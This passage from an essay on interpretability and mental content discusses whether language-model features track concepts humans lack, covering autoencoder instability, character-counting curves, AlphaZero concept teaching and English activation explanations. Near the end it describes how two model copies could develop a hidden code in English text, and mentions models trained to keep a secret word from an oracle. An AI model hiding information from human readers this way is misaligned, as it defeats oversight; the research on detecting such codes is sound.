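Whether networks have features that match no human concept depends largely on what counts as a human concept. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that standard, the category of words containing "coff" became a human concept no later than when Ronge and colleagues described it. A concept that people do not use may therefore be one that they could easily learn. The evidence from classifiers supports the claim that networks use such learnable concepts more strongly than the claim that they use concepts nobody could state.

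Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, give a reason to expect a classifier's features to differ from human concepts. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate and deal with many different tasks, and a classifier does neither. This argument is persuasive for a network that only sorts pictures, but much weaker for a language model, which learns from human communication and has to predict text on the many subjects people write about.

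Freiesleben also doubts that networks store human concepts in single units. In a well-known study of image classifiers, even the best units overlapped by at most 30 per cent with the parts of a picture that showed the relevant concept. If networks spread familiar concepts over many units, an unlabelled feature might be a fragment of such a concept and make no sense alone.

### Which explanations the evidence supports

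Language models do have features that match no concept people ordinarily use. Examples include features for letter fragments, for the first letter of the next word and for adjusting confidence, and researchers have found a description for each. The evidence is therefore strongest for features that track narrow but describable properties. Some properties need mathematics for a full account, as shown by the pair of features that regulates confidence and the features for addition on a clock. Mixtures are probably the main reason descriptions of single neurons fail, and they may account for many of the autoencoder features that experts found incoherent. Artefacts also occur, but the studies differ on how much they matter.

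No study has isolated a feature that clearly represents one property and shown that the property has no description. Such features could exist, because many features remain unexplained, perhaps a fifth to nearly half of those in the Gemma study and more than half of the dense ones. But attempts to explain them have been limited. The experts in the Gemma study spent about a minute on each feature they judged by hand, and most labelers look only at the text that activates a feature, not at how the feature affects the output.

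Researchers could run several easy tests before concluding that F's property has no description. They could look for a second feature that covers the commas F leaves out, sort F's examples into groups and label each group separately, and check whether the words in W share a first letter or some other simple property. They could also check whether F changes the model's confidence. The hundreds of failed guesses in the story were all rules about the text around the comma, so they rule out almost none of these possibilities.

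## Whether an unlabelled feature has one content or many

If someone finds a description that fits F, others may fit just as well. F might then represent one of the things they describe, several of them, or nothing definite. To decide which, we need to know why the descriptions compete.

### Three kinds of indeterminacy

F might have a single content that our evidence does not yet settle. This is evidential indeterminacy, and more observations can cure it.

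We might instead be asking about the wrong part of the network, since it can be unclear which state carries the content, a problem called vehicle indeterminacy. The letters "carp" in "carpet" do not represent a fish, because the whole word is the unit that has a meaning. F could likewise be only part of the unit that has content, and a labeler could still find a convincing label for it.

Finally, F might be the right unit and still have no definite content. Its content is factually indeterminate if nothing about the network, its training or its use makes one description right and competing descriptions wrong. Fodor thought teleological theories left the content of the frog's visual state indeterminate in this way.

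A tie between two descriptions can have any of these causes, and collecting more activations removes only ties that are evidential.

### Two descriptions that tie

F counts as active at a comma if its activation there is above 1. In the twelve example sentences, F is active at the commas after "lunch", "socks", "rains", "cold", "1987" and "No". It is inactive at those after "supper", "pears", "snows", "late", "Yes" and "Tom". Someone who suspects that F concerns spelling, as several real features do, might propose the three descriptions in the table.

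Precision is the share of the commas covered by a description that activate F. Recall is the share of the commas activating F that the description covers. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are high.

| Description of the comma | Commas covered | F active at | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word before it contains a *c* | 3 | 3 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
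| The word before it contains no *e* | 8 | 6 | 75% | 100% | 0.86 |
| The last five characters before it, ignoring spaces, include no *e* | 8 | 6 | 75% | 100% | 0.86 |

The two descriptions about *e* cover the same eight commas, wrongly including the ones after "snows" and "Tom". To separate these descriptions, we need sentences in which the last word and the last five characters differ. The activations below are invented, like F's other activations.

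| New sentence | No *e* in the word | No *e* in the last five characters | Activation of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| After breakfast, the rain stopped. | Does not cover it ("breakfast") | Covers it ("kfast") | 6.3 |
| When he sat, the chair broke. | Covers it ("sat") | Does not cover it ("hesat") | 5.9 |

Each description gets one new sentence right and one wrong. Over all fourteen sentences, both have a precision of 7/9 (78 per cent) and a recall of 7/8 (88 per cent), so they are still tied.

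Even a result that favoured one description would not settle F's content. F's activation after "breakfast" is an error if F represents something about the last word, and its activation after "sat" is an error if F represents something about the last five characters. Any mismatch can mean either that the description is wrong or that F has made an error. Joining the two descriptions with "or" would cover both new sentences, but we could explain away every error F ever made in the same way.

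### What could break the tie

How later layers use F might favour one description. Suppose deleting F only after "breakfast" makes the model's prediction worse, while deleting it only after "sat" makes no difference. If many similar pairs showed the same pattern, a teleological theorist could treat the response to "sat" as a by-product and favour the description about five characters.

F's position among other features might help too. If the features nearest to F responded to the spelling of whole words, F would probably do so as well. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* defends the view that a language model captures a word's meaning through such relations. On this view, the more nearest neighbours a word shares across two models, the more similarly they capture its meaning. So F's neighbours would have to stay the same from one autoencoder to another.

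*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would. It measured how much features overlap when they are active together, using autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M. The result depended partly on the autoencoder's design, for example on whether it had a bias term. Some of F's position could therefore come from the tool that extracted it.

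If neither use nor position favours one description, F may still have a coarser content. It might represent roughly that there is no *e* just before the comma, with no fact about whether "just before" means one word or five characters. F's activation would then be clearly accurate after "lunch" and borderline after "breakfast". Many ordinary concepts have borderline cases, so this would be a mild form of factual indeterminacy. It would be more serious if the tied descriptions had nothing in common.

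### Detecting, separating and approximating a concept

Precision and recall measure how well a description predicts F. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a more exact account of how a feature can match a concept. They treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it, and they define three increasingly strict relations between the two sets.

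| Relation | What it requires of F | "Contains a *c*" | "Contains no *e*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | F is active at every comma the concept covers | Yes | No, F is inactive after "snows" and "Tom" |
| Separation | F is also inactive at every other comma in the data | No, F is active after "rains", "1987" and "No" | No |
| Approximation | F and the concept match across the whole activation space, including points outside the data, up to a chosen tolerance | Unknown | Unknown |

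F detects the concept with the lower F1 score but not the one with the higher score. A labeler who wants the best overall fit would therefore choose a different description from one who wants F never to miss a case.

Approximation is most relevant to the tie, because two concepts can agree throughout the data and differ outside it. But Zhang and colleagues measure approximation with a weighting, which the researcher must choose, that sets how much each region of activation space counts. If two concepts differ only in regions that no text ever reaches, the choice of weighting could determine which of them F approximates better.

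The account also explains why one feature may be the wrong unit of analysis. In the simplest autoencoders, a flat boundary separates the inputs that activate a feature from those that do not. If the inputs that fall under a concept are surrounded by other inputs, one flat boundary cannot separate the two groups, but several together sometimes can. In an artificial example of this kind, the F1 score rose from 0.41 with one feature to 0.89 with seven. A feature that seems to respond to unrelated inputs might therefore supply one side of the boundary around a concept.

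Zhang and colleagues compared features with human concepts in 36 autoencoders for the model Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they considered the features that covered at least 70 per cent of the tokens beginning with that letter, and chose the one active on the fewest inputs. This feature matched the letter in only 5 per cent of cases. The feature for *b*, for instance, also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". A rule written for it scored 0.93 on tokens set aside for testing, but the rule's F1 score on the model's whole vocabulary was only 0.55. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such features track something like "the letter near the start".

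This shows how a good score on a sample can hide evidential indeterminacy, and it leaves open whether the response to "getBean" is an error. Zhang and colleagues count the set of inputs that activate a feature as a concept in its own right. On that definition, every feature matches exactly one concept perfectly, and no feature can misrepresent anything. The definition is useful for measuring how far features differ from human concepts, but not for determining what a feature represents.

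Allowing for features that match no human concept changes what it means for a feature to have many contents. Zhang and colleagues discuss a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Nick Cammarata suggests that it detects a shape the two share. If he is right, the neuron seemed to have two contents only because people described its inputs with the words "cat" and "car".

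### Retraining the autoencoder

All this assumes that F is the right thing to describe. An autoencoder starts with random weights set by a number called the seed. If its features were the network's own units, autoencoders with different seeds should find the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other and counted the two as the same if their directions were similar enough. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of them, and those with about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent. When they trained nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in one appeared in none of the others.

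Some of the features that did not reappear had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its best match in another autoencoder responded to short groups of letters inside longer words. A clear label therefore does not guarantee that a direction functions as a unit in the network. Paulo and Belrose recommend viewing an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

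*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports more agreement among 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders. About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, and 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used other models, larger autoencoders and a stricter test for a match.

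Although the unstable features differed from run to run, together they occupied much the same part of the activation space. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation lies in a plane, 3 units east and 1 unit north of the origin. One autoencoder might learn the directions east and north, and another might learn the two diagonals:

(3, 1) = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

(3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1)

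Both sums are exact and use two terms, so the reconstruction gives no reason to prefer either. If the network uses only the position in the plane, neither pair of directions belongs to the network more than the other. In a test with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in one plane, the features outside the plane reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

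If F is one of several equally good directions in such a plane, we should ask what the plane represents rather than what F represents. F might be one of these directions, since it responds to punctuation, as many unstable features do. But removing F noticeably harms the model's predictions, while removing unstable features usually does little harm. Retraining with new seeds would directly test whether F is stable.

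More training reduces instability, but in the GPT-2 study about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. An older autoencoder design had only 0.3 per cent unstable features, but it accounted for less of the variation in the activations (83 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the main design). How determinate a network's units look therefore depends partly on which autoencoder researchers choose.

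### Good labels from random networks

Another test is to apply an autoencoder to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of many sizes with randomly set weights. In many settings, the features got label scores similar to those from trained models, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations about equally well.

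A random network still receives real text, and different words produce different activations, so an autoencoder can find patterns that come from the text alone. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that the interpretable features from random networks tend to be simple, such as a response to one token. Retraining distinguishes random networks from trained ones better than labels do. In the GPT-2 study, the share of stable features collapsed when the network was random, though label scores could remain high.

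Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network but fixed either the autoencoder's feature directions or its activation patterns at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. In a separate experiment on artificial data with known features, three of four leading autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

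These results make labels weak evidence of content. A labeler may describe a direction in a random network well, even though the direction has no function because no training has shaped it. Claims that a feature in a trained network has content therefore need other support, such as evidence that later layers use the feature, though the results do not show that such features lack content. F has some of that support but no label, so by this standard the case that it has content is stronger than the case for many labelled features.

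### Splitting

When researchers train a larger autoencoder, several specific features often replace a broad one. Zhang and colleagues call a split clean when the specific features together cover the same inputs as the broad one and barely overlap. Suppose a small autoencoder has one feature for all commas, and a larger one has F for some commas and a second feature for the rest. The network is the same in both cases, so it cannot have gained or lost a content.

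Content can still be determinate when a feature splits cleanly. A network could represent both that something is a comma and that it is an F-comma, as a person can think of something both as furniture and as a chair. But real features often don't nest this way. Every word that begins with "wa" begins with "w", so the feature for "wa" should cover part of what the feature for "w" covers. Zhang and colleagues checked 58,104 pairs of this kind and found proper nesting in only 0.8 per cent. In 39 per cent, the two sets of words had merged, including those for "wa" and "w", and in 29 per cent neither feature's inputs contained the other's.

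Specific features can also leave gaps in a broad one. In one autoencoder with about 4,000 features, the main feature for *s* missed 682 tokens that begin with that letter, and a feature for the fragment "st" covered 306 of them. As with the "sta" feature that skipped "state", the gaps arose from how the autoencoder divided tokens among its features. Paulo and Belrose also found that the features of autoencoders trained with different seeds overlapped less as the autoencoders grew larger, so a bigger autoencoder does not bring us closer to one correct list of features.

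### Counting the characters in a line

Some of these difficulties may arise because a direction is the wrong shape. Many documents limit each line to a fixed number of characters. To predict where the lines break, a language model needs to track the length of the current line, but it receives tokens, not characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks.

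Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that depend on the number of characters since the last line break. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so both are active at 50. The ranges get wider as the count rises. No word names such a range, and the activating texts have no common subject. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they were at first confused by dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks. They understood the features' roles only after testing them on text wrapped to chosen widths.

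They then averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. Each of the ten features covers a stretch of this curve, and a position on the curve gives the count. So the curve as a whole encodes a familiar quantity, even though the individual features are hard to name.

The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. Deleting the six dimensions had a large effect on predictions only where a line break came next. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activations at the end of a 42-character line with the average activations for another character count, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line. Attention heads compare the curve with a similar one for the width of earlier lines, and later layers combine the remaining space with the length of the next word.

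Gurnee and colleagues also caused the model to make an error by inserting "@@", which separates sections in listings of code changes, into ordinary text. The attention heads that normally attend to the last line break also attended to the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the next line break correctly. We can explain this as a mistaken count if the curve represents the number of characters since the last line break, but we cannot yet explain any of F's activations in this way.

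T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats much of the study on publicly available models. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B is most active about 62 characters into the line, and one in Gemma 2 9B about 69 characters in. Automatic labels for such features often sounded plausible but left out their role in tracking position. A labeler works from the words at those positions, which have little to do with that role.

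### Fragments of curves

Concepts other than character counts also have curved structures. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found such structures in Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, colours, dates and days of the week, then asked how autoencoders represent them.

An autoencoder could represent a curve with a small, fixed group of features whose directions span the whole curve, or it could divide the curve into stretches and give each stretch its own feature. Bhalla and colleagues tested five autoencoder designs and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Many partly redundant features cover overlapping pieces of the curve, and rebuilding it takes far more features than it has dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some respond to the last digit, and so are active for one year in every ten, while others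 carry information about the decade.

This may explain why features change from seed to seed. One autoencoder might cut a curve at 30, 50 and 70 characters and another at 40, 60 and 80, and both could rebuild it equally well. Bhalla and colleagues warn that someone who inspects a single piece may find no meaning in it, or a spurious one. Gurnee and colleagues, however, found very similar ranges in autoencoders of three sizes, apart from some features that had split according to the width of the line. They suggest that the start of the line gives the ranges a natural anchor. If so, the division of a curve may be less arbitrary when the curve has a clear endpoint.

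F is not part of the character-counting curve, because its activation is 6.9 after "If it rains" and 0.2 after "If it snows", though both have 11 characters. It could still be part of some other structure, which researchers could check by looking for features whose activity rises or falls systematically with F's. Bhalla and colleagues used a method of this kind to group features without labels. They recovered the structures for temperature and colour, and also found one they had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

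### Whether curves remove the puzzle

The curve resolves most of the puzzle about the counting features. Once we know which quantity they track, we can describe a feature that seemed to have no label as "active from about 35 to 55 characters". The labelers failed because they considered this narrow feature alone.

In other cases, the puzzle is what the curve represents, rather than what a single feature represents. Gurnee and colleagues could draw their curve because they had worked out which quantity to vary, and they note that this becomes difficult when a variable is complex or hard to measure. We might use a method that groups features to find a smooth curve and show that the model uses it, without anyone being able to say what changes along it. We would then know which state is the vehicle but not what its content is.

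Even a curve that we can name may have more than one candidate content. In a fixed-width font, every character takes up the same space, so a line's length on the page always rises with its number of characters. The counting curve could represent either. If someone wrapped the text in a font with wide and narrow letters, lines of similar length can have different numbers of characters, and we could test which of the two the model tracks. If the model had never learned from such text, its training might not favour either answer. But the two contents are so similar that little would depend on the choice, and both are far more informative than "active before some line breaks".

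### What the five views make of these results

The counting curve fits the nonconceptualist view because it carries fine-grained information about a quantity without requiring the network to have the concept of a character. Its widening ranges resemble the way people and animals perceive number, so it is a good candidate for analog content. At one point on the curve, for example, the content might be a range of counts around 42 rather than exactly 42. But nonconceptualists still need to identify a state that has this content, and the retraining results show that a single feature may not be such a state.

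The counting study is a problem for the view that content needs a concept to state it. Gurnee and colleagues already had the concepts of a character and a line, but at first they could not say what the features represented. The network did not change when they worked it out, so a defender of the view has to allow, as with F, that a feature's content may be stated by a sentence nobody has thought of yet. The defender can more easily account for the tied descriptions of F, by saying that there is no answer to which one is right until we find a concept that fits.

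Teleological theorists can explain most of these results. Training favoured the curve because it helped to predict line breaks, which also explains why the response to "@@" is an error. A direction in a random network has no content, even if its label fits well, because it has no such history. Teleological theorists can also accept that autoencoders divide activations in different ways, because they assign content to whatever state the network uses. For structural theorists, the curve is a natural unit, but they need its link to line breaks to explain why it represents characters rather than, say, temperatures.

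Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as true descriptions of the same computation, but say that describing it only through separate features makes it needlessly complicated. Egan therefore need not choose between them, though she could prefer the curve as the simpler account of what the network computes and treat "characters in the line" as a gloss. She could likewise choose whichever of the tied descriptions of F helps to explain the ability under study.

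These results mean that Cappelen and Dever need stronger evidence for alien content than a feature nobody can label. Such a feature might be a fragment of a structure with a familiar content, or one of many equally good directions in a plane. None of these studies reports a better candidate, which would be a whole structure that reappears when researchers retrain the autoencoder, that later layers use, and that people still can't describe after studying it as a whole.

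## Whether people can learn a content they had no concept for

The labelers may have failed with F only because they lacked a concept for it. People acquire new concepts, and someone who studied F for long enough might come to see what F-commas share. In that case, F would match no concept people have now, but they could learn one that fits. If nobody could learn to see what F-commas share, F might not match any concept humans can form.

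### What would count as acquiring the concept

Suppose a teacher shows a student several hundred commas and tells her which ones activate F. If she has acquired the concept, she should be able to sort new commas as F does, without reading F's activation from a screen. She should still be able to do so a month later, as Kelly's re-identification condition requires. She should also be able to use the concept in reasoning she has not practised, such as rewriting a sentence so that its comma no longer activates F, or working out whether a writer who avoids commas that activate F could have written a certain letter. If she could only sort commas, she would have a knack rather than a concept by the standards of Evans and Shea.

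She would not need to define the concept. Most people can recognise a friend's voice, and notice when someone else sounds like that friend, without being able to say what makes the voice distinctive.

The student also shouldn't agree with F every time, because if F's activation after "No" is an error, she would learn the error by copying F perfectly. Such learning is easier to study in chess because a plan can turn out badly regardless of the network's activations.

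### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for concepts that chess players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

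They began with the lines of play that AlphaZero chose and compared them with lines it had considered and rejected. For each pair, they looked for a direction v in the network's activation space that scored the chosen line higher at every move t:

v · zₜ (chosen) > v · zₜ (rejected)

Here z is the network's activation. If two neurons had activations of 2 and 5 in the chosen line and 2 and 3 in the rejected one, a direction that used only the second neuron would separate the two lines. Many directions can satisfy such conditions, so Schut and colleagues took the one with the smallest total weight on the neurons, which tends to use few neurons. When a plan works by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, they reverse the inequality.

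Many of these directions represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, Schut and colleagues used positions where two strong versions of it preferred different moves. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the early version on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The teachability test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

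The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would have passed the teaching test and 17 or 18 would have passed both.

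The novelty filter measures what is missing from AlphaZero's representations of human games. This is only indirect evidence about what human thought lacks, since a grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get the chance to play it.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts. The puzzles were positions in which a concept's direction favoured AlphaZero's chosen line, and the researchers divided them at random between the first and last phases.

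In the first phase, the players solved about four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's play | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
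| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about 5 per cent of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real but far from certain. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

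What the players learned is less clear. Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, although they had made that comparison with the AI student. They acknowledge that the second phase may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with players this strong, who look for such moves anyway. But the players had also just seen the kind of moves AlphaZero tends to play, which could help with any concept.

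In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, which let White give up the queen later for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before training on this concept and two of four afterward.

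Familiar chess terms are enough to explain that plan. The way AlphaZero combined known ideas seemed new to the players, and one of them called a move it prepared "not natural". The players gave written accounts of their thinking, but the description of the concept comes from Schut and colleagues, who warn that it may not capture the concept fully. They also admit that it may not be immediately clear what two of the concept's puzzles have in common. The study therefore gives some evidence that the players could apply the concepts to new cases, but little that they could state them. Its three phases did not test whether the players could still apply the concepts months later.

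In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim call these concepts "alien, but learnable". The scores are some evidence that the concepts are learnable, but they may just be unfamiliar combinations of ideas that grandmasters already had.

### Human concepts in another chess network

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, rather than new ones, in a chess network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes to recognise six concepts, such as control of the centre, from the network's activations. The probes were up to 85 per cent accurate in the early layers, but accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. Guessing would give about 50 per cent.

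Lomasov and colleagues also used positions from Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start and so makes memorised openings useless. Their most accurate type of probe, trained on ordinary chess, detected a strong outpost for a knight 84 per cent of the time in ordinary positions but 72 per cent in Chess960. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, and that its deeper layers develop "alien representations".

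The second conclusion goes beyond the evidence. A low score shows that a human concept is hard to read from a layer, but not that a different concept has replaced it. The last layers have to produce a move and may no longer need to represent the centre. Chess960 would still be a good further test for the grandmasters, because someone who had learned a concept, and not just the look of typical positions, should often be able to apply it after an unfamiliar start.

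### Teaching new words to a model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tested their proposal for new words on Google's Gemma model. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word in its vocabulary. They added a word, put it in requests and adjusted only its embedding until the model favoured responses with a chosen property over responses without it. Since nothing else in the model changed, the word could only bring out abilities the model already had.

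One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of a given length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met the limits in the test with the ordinary word, but often did with the new one. Another new word stood for diversity. Without it, Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7 when trying to find a secret number from 1 to 9, and had only about a 20 per cent chance of finding it after 100 guesses. Random guessing gives a 69 per cent chance after ten. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chances.

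In these experiments, people taught the model a concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried to learn one from it by having Gemma score its own responses and training a word on the best and worst of them, so that the word meant "good" by Gemma's scoring. When they asked for responses that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for responses that were extremely "not good". The "good" responses used rich, effusive language, and the "not good" ones included refusals to answer. The difference in scores is small, but the word helped people find out what Gemma rates highly, and they could describe it in ordinary English.

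### Asking the model what its word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested whether a model could explain such words itself. They taught Gemma seven words without definitions, using 2,100 examples of responses with some property for each word, and then asked it what each word meant. Its explanation of the word for wrong answers was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

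A model can make up an explanation, so Hewitt and colleagues tested each explanation by putting it into the request in place of the new word. To get the longer descriptions, they asked Gemma a dozen questions about the word and had a stronger model condense the replies into an instruction. They also tested single words that Gemma had offered as synonyms. In the table, 0 per cent is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100 per cent is behaviour that matches the training examples.

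| Property | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven properties | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples 1.2, so a score of 98 per cent for single-sentence answers means answers of about two sentences. Most of the descriptions worked well, but the one for the word that made Gemma use "like" often scored only 32 per cent. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that even this score came partly from the stronger model detecting how often "like" appeared in Gemma's replies. If so, Gemma was using "like" often without describing that property.

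Some synonyms worked although they seem unrelated to the property they stand for. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word it had learned for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a later summary of the work, "lack" matched the learned word even better than "single-sentence" did, because it also produced the same terse tone.

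Anyone who reads the answers can say that they are short and clipped, so the content connected with "lack" is familiar and English can express it. Only its connection with that word is strange.

Another of the new words stood for a property that people can define but probably could not recognise in a response. A response had the property if Gemini gave it a higher average probability than a reference response. Gemma produced such responses 67 per cent of the time when the request used the new word, compared with 28 per cent when the request gave five examples instead.

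Researchers could try the method on F by training a new word on sentences with F-commas, asking the model to describe the word, and checking whether the description leads the model to write commas that activate F. But the training examples would include F's errors, so the word would mean something closer to "F-comma" than to "gloobish".

### Turning activations into English

*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. This training needs questions with known answers, so the trained model learns from cases that people can already describe and has to generalise to anything else.

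An oracle can also fail to report something that the activations contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses models that have learned to keep a word secret in a guessing game. Further training an oracle on those models' activations could leave it unable to report particular concepts, although one might expect the training to make it a better specialist. If an oracle could not describe F, the reason might therefore be a defect in the oracle.

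*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need known answers. One copy of a model turns an activation into a paragraph of English, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The autoencoders accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

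English output can carry information about a content that English lacks if the writer and reader share a code. Two people could agree that "Buy 82 eggs" means that F's activation is 8.2, but someone who knew English and not the code would learn nothing about F from the sentence. The two copies could develop such a code, since the reward depends only on reconstruction. To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalise the writer for drifting too far from this starting point. But a model can still respond to an ordinary English word in a way that people would not expect, as the example of "lack" shows.

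There is good evidence that much of the text in these descriptions means what it appears to mean. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and altering related words. They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. The model's rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In another case, descriptions of an early version of the model's activations helped them find faulty training data that had made it answer English questions in Russian.

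Other details in the descriptions are false. A description might name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Such a detail could still help the second copy rebuild the activation if it conveys the right theme, so accurate reconstruction does not show that every statement is true. The 20 to 40 per cent of variation that the descriptions leave out could be noise, or ordinary detail that didn't fit. It could also include features like F, but the gap does not show that their content cannot be expressed.

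We could apply the method to F by deleting F from an activation and checking whether the description changes. People who had read only the descriptions could then try to predict F on new commas. If the second copy of the model could recover F's activation from the text but people could not, the text would probably be working as a code. If people could predict F, English would have been enough to teach them at least how F behaves.

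### What success would show

If a student passed every test with F, people could add a word for F's content to English. Cappelen and Dever could say that the content had been alien until then, but teaching can remove this kind of alienness. A content that people could never learn would be more interesting, and it is closer to what Richardson means by an alien language.

Someone who thinks that content requires a concept could reply that the student had formed her own concept, which happened to sort commas as F does. Stich's list of the properties that trigger Fido's response to bones shows that matching responses do not prove that two systems share a content. Similarly, the grandmasters may have found AlphaZero's moves for reasons that play no part in how AlphaZero chooses them.

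For a teleological theorist, the most revealing cases would be those where the student's judgment did not match F's activation. Suppose she said that the comma after "No" did not belong with the others, although F was active there, and deleting F at that comma improved the model's predictions. That would suggest that she had learned what F is for, not just when it is active. Chess allows a similar check, since a player who departs from AlphaZero's plan can be right.

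A nonconceptualist could explain the student's learning the way Peacocke explained how people acquire the concept of timbre. The student might register what F-commas share before she has a concept of it. But this would be evidence of nonconceptual content in the student rather than in F. Egan could accept the new word as another gloss.

Success would be more impressive with a scientific model. Suppose a network trained on proteins had a feature that nobody could label, and biologists later discovered a property it tracked. They could confirm the property in experiments that did not involve the network. The character-counting features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are only partly similar, because the researchers who eventually explained them already had the concept of a character.

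### What failure would show

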